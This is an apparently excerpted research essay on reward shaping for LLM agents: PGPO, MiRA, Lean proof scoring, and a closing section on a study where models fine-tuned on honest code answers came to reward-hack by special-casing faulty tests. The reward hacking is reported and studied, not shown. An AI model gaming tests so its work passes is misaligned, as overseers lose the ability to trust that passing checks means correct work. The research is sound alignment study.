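*PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained agents on household chores described in text (the ALFWorld benchmark) and in a simulated online shop. Existing methods penalize every action in a failed attempt, including useful ones. In one of the paper's examples, the task is to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent opens the cabinet and then goes to a countertop, while in another it only repeats the command to go to the cabinet.

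In PGPO, the potential of a situation is the average discounted return of all attempts in the group that passed through it. Two situations count as the same if the environment displays identical text. An action such as opening a cabinet can therefore earn credit in a failed attempt if other attempts that got that far went on to succeed.

The program compares each potential difference only with those of other actions taken in the same situation. These actions all share the same current potential, so it drops out of the comparison and the credit depends only on where each action leads. Nothing later in the attempt cancels this step-by-step credit. Zheng and colleagues state that they use the potentials as a training signal, without the invariance guarantee.

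PGPO's potential is also an estimate of the value function, so the potential difference is the temporal-difference error that a critic would have supplied. PGPO therefore mostly replaces a missing critic, and an ordinary actor-critic agent with no bonus could become attached to the same intermediate steps.

With PGPO, the smaller of two models completed 93.0% of ALFWorld tasks of familiar types, compared with 90.2% with GiGPO, the method PGPO extends. On unseen tasks, it completed 88.7% with PGPO, 84.8% with GiGPO and 90.2% with a third method, HGPO. With the larger model, PGPO was best on familiar tasks but worst of the three on unseen ones, at 90.8% compared with 92.2% for GiGPO and 92.1% for HGPO. This shouldn't be read as a sign of changed values, because the gaps are small and the three random seeds behind PGPO's averages varied the evaluation, not the training.

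Web navigation gives a stronger case for lasting effects. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) had a large model break each task into subgoals, such as clicking the "clone" button on the way to copying a code repository. They then trained a second network to predict progress on a scale from 0 to 1. Its training scores rise steadily from one subgoal to the next and reach 1 at the end of a successful attempt. The bonus on each step is the change in predicted progress multiplied by a constant α.

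An agent built on Google's Gemma 3 model completed 71 of 165 tasks (43.0%) with this method, called MiRA, and 58 (35.1%) with WebRL, an earlier method that rewards only success. With so few tasks, chance could account for part of the gap.

Wang and colleagues are inconsistent about the guarantee. They first say that their method, like other practical methods, relaxes it. Later they say that the progress network doesn't bias the optimal policy, because a separate critic learns only from final success.

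The separate critic can't ensure this, because the final potential isn't zero: a failed attempt keeps whatever progress it made. Suppose α is 1 and there is no discounting. One policy succeeds half the time and otherwise gets nowhere, so it averages 0.5 in task reward and 0.5 in final progress. Another succeeds 45% of the time and otherwise gets two-thirds of the way. It averages 0.45 in task reward and about 0.82 in progress, so the bonus makes the less successful policy the better one. (They also leave γ out of the bonus, as the designers of the running robot did.)

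Keeping the critic separate also keeps the bonus in the updates for longer. An ordinary shaped critic gradually learns the potentials, which removes the bonus from the updates, but a critic that learns only from final success never learns them. Part of the advantage in MiRA is a one-step error, so reaching a subgoal can keep producing positive updates until training ends. If updates form an agent's values, this agent is more likely to come to value its subgoals than one trained with standard potential-based shaping.

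Wang and colleagues' data suggest a way to test whether MiRA-trained agents pursue subgoals for their own sake. When a MiRA-trained agent completed every subgoal, it succeeded 79% of the time, and only 60% of its successful attempts had completed every subgoal. Agents therefore often complete every subgoal but fail the task, or succeed without completing every subgoal, even on tasks not designed to separate the two. If MiRA agents completed every subgoal and still failed more often than WebRL agents with the same overall success rate, that would be some evidence that they do pursue subgoals for their own sake. A bad list of subgoals could also cause some of these failures, but it would affect both agents.

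The third system writes mathematical proofs for Lean, a program that checks formal proofs step by step. Kim and Yun gave every step of a valid proof a score of 1. In a failed proof, the steps before the first error got −0.05 and the rest got −0.1. They subtracted the group's success rate from each score and added the result to the GRPO advantage of the step's first token, which usually names the proof technique.

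With 64 attempts per problem, one of Kim and Yun's models solved 59.2% of a set of competition problems, compared with 57.9% after GRPO alone and 56.7% before either kind of training. On a set of university-level problems, all three figures were about 19%. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each step with later scores as well as its own, which reduced the result on the competition problems from 59.2% to 57.5%.

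They connect their scores to shaping through an ideal potential, which is the probability that the proof so far can still be completed. This probability falls to zero at the first error. They don't estimate it, but they point out that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of some potential, calculated backwards from the end of the proof. They explicitly claim no guarantee of optimality.

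They are right not to, because the invariance theorem requires each state to have one potential, whichever path the agent takes from it. A valid five-step proof has a total score of 5, so the potential of the theorem before any proof steps would have to be −5. A five-step attempt that goes wrong at the third step scores −0.4, so the potential of that same starting state would have to be +0.4. Because the two totals differ, they don't cancel when the program compares the attempts. If a separate potential for each path were enough, even the bicycle's one-sided bonus would qualify as potential-based.

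### Right answers, wrong habits

None of these results shows what else a model learns while it learns to succeed. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner, 2025) studied this directly by testing whether a model could learn reward hacking from examples that contained none. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designer didn't intend.

GPT-4o-mini had to write short programs. Each problem came with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by special-casing the wrong one. The researchers counted any such special-casing as a hack. They first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then sampled ten answers per problem, kept only honest ones, and checked them by hand, which left 146 examples. They fine-tuned the model on these examples after removing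 the instruction to pass the tests.

On new problems of the same kind, the fine-tuned model hacked significantly more often than the original. Leaving the instruction in place during fine-tuning reduced hacking. Training on honest answers without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as training only on hacks with the instruction. A reader objected that this last comparison is unfair because a model trained with the instruction may learn to hack only when told to.

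The likely cause is the reasoning the model wrote before each answer, which was also in the training text. In half of these passages the model mentioned the test cases, in 32% it stated an intention to pass them, and in 20% it noted that one was wrong. The final programs were honest, but training also made this kind of reasoning more likely. Turner took the result as support for his earlier view that training strengthens the computations behind a rewarded output as well as the output itself.

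Another reader pointed out that this treats two claims as one. Few people would dispute that training on a written line of reasoning makes that reasoning more likely. It's less certain that training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced the text, because the network might learn an easier way to produce the same words. Training on the programs without the reasoning would help isolate the cause, and Azarbal and colleagues agreed that this would be a valuable test.

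Azarbal and colleagues also fine-tuned other OpenAI models on the same examples. Hacking rose in GPT-4o but fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot before the training. In every model, though, removing the instruction led to more hacking than keeping it. The effect has appeared only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and they say it is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack.

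The experiment is good evidence that correct labels on outcomes don't determine what a model learns. Every example had an honest final answer, yet the model's behaviour got worse even on problems from the same distribution.

But the experiment used supervised fine-tuning, with no bonus and no potential, so it did not test potential-based shaping. The models it compared also learned from different prompt-answer pairs, so the results give no reason to expect a difference between two models whose updates are identical, as they are when the group average removes the bonus.

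A similar coding task could test shaping itself. The model would revise its program over several steps, and the potential would be the share of visible tests that the current draft passes. The potential would return to zero when the model submits, and only a correct program would earn the final reward. If training compares total rewards within a group, the shaping bonus can't affect how often the model hacks. With step-by-step credit, the model would get positive credit for making the faulty test pass and negative credit only later, at submission. Comparing how often models trained in these two ways special-case new problems would show whether the early credit leaves a lasting habit.
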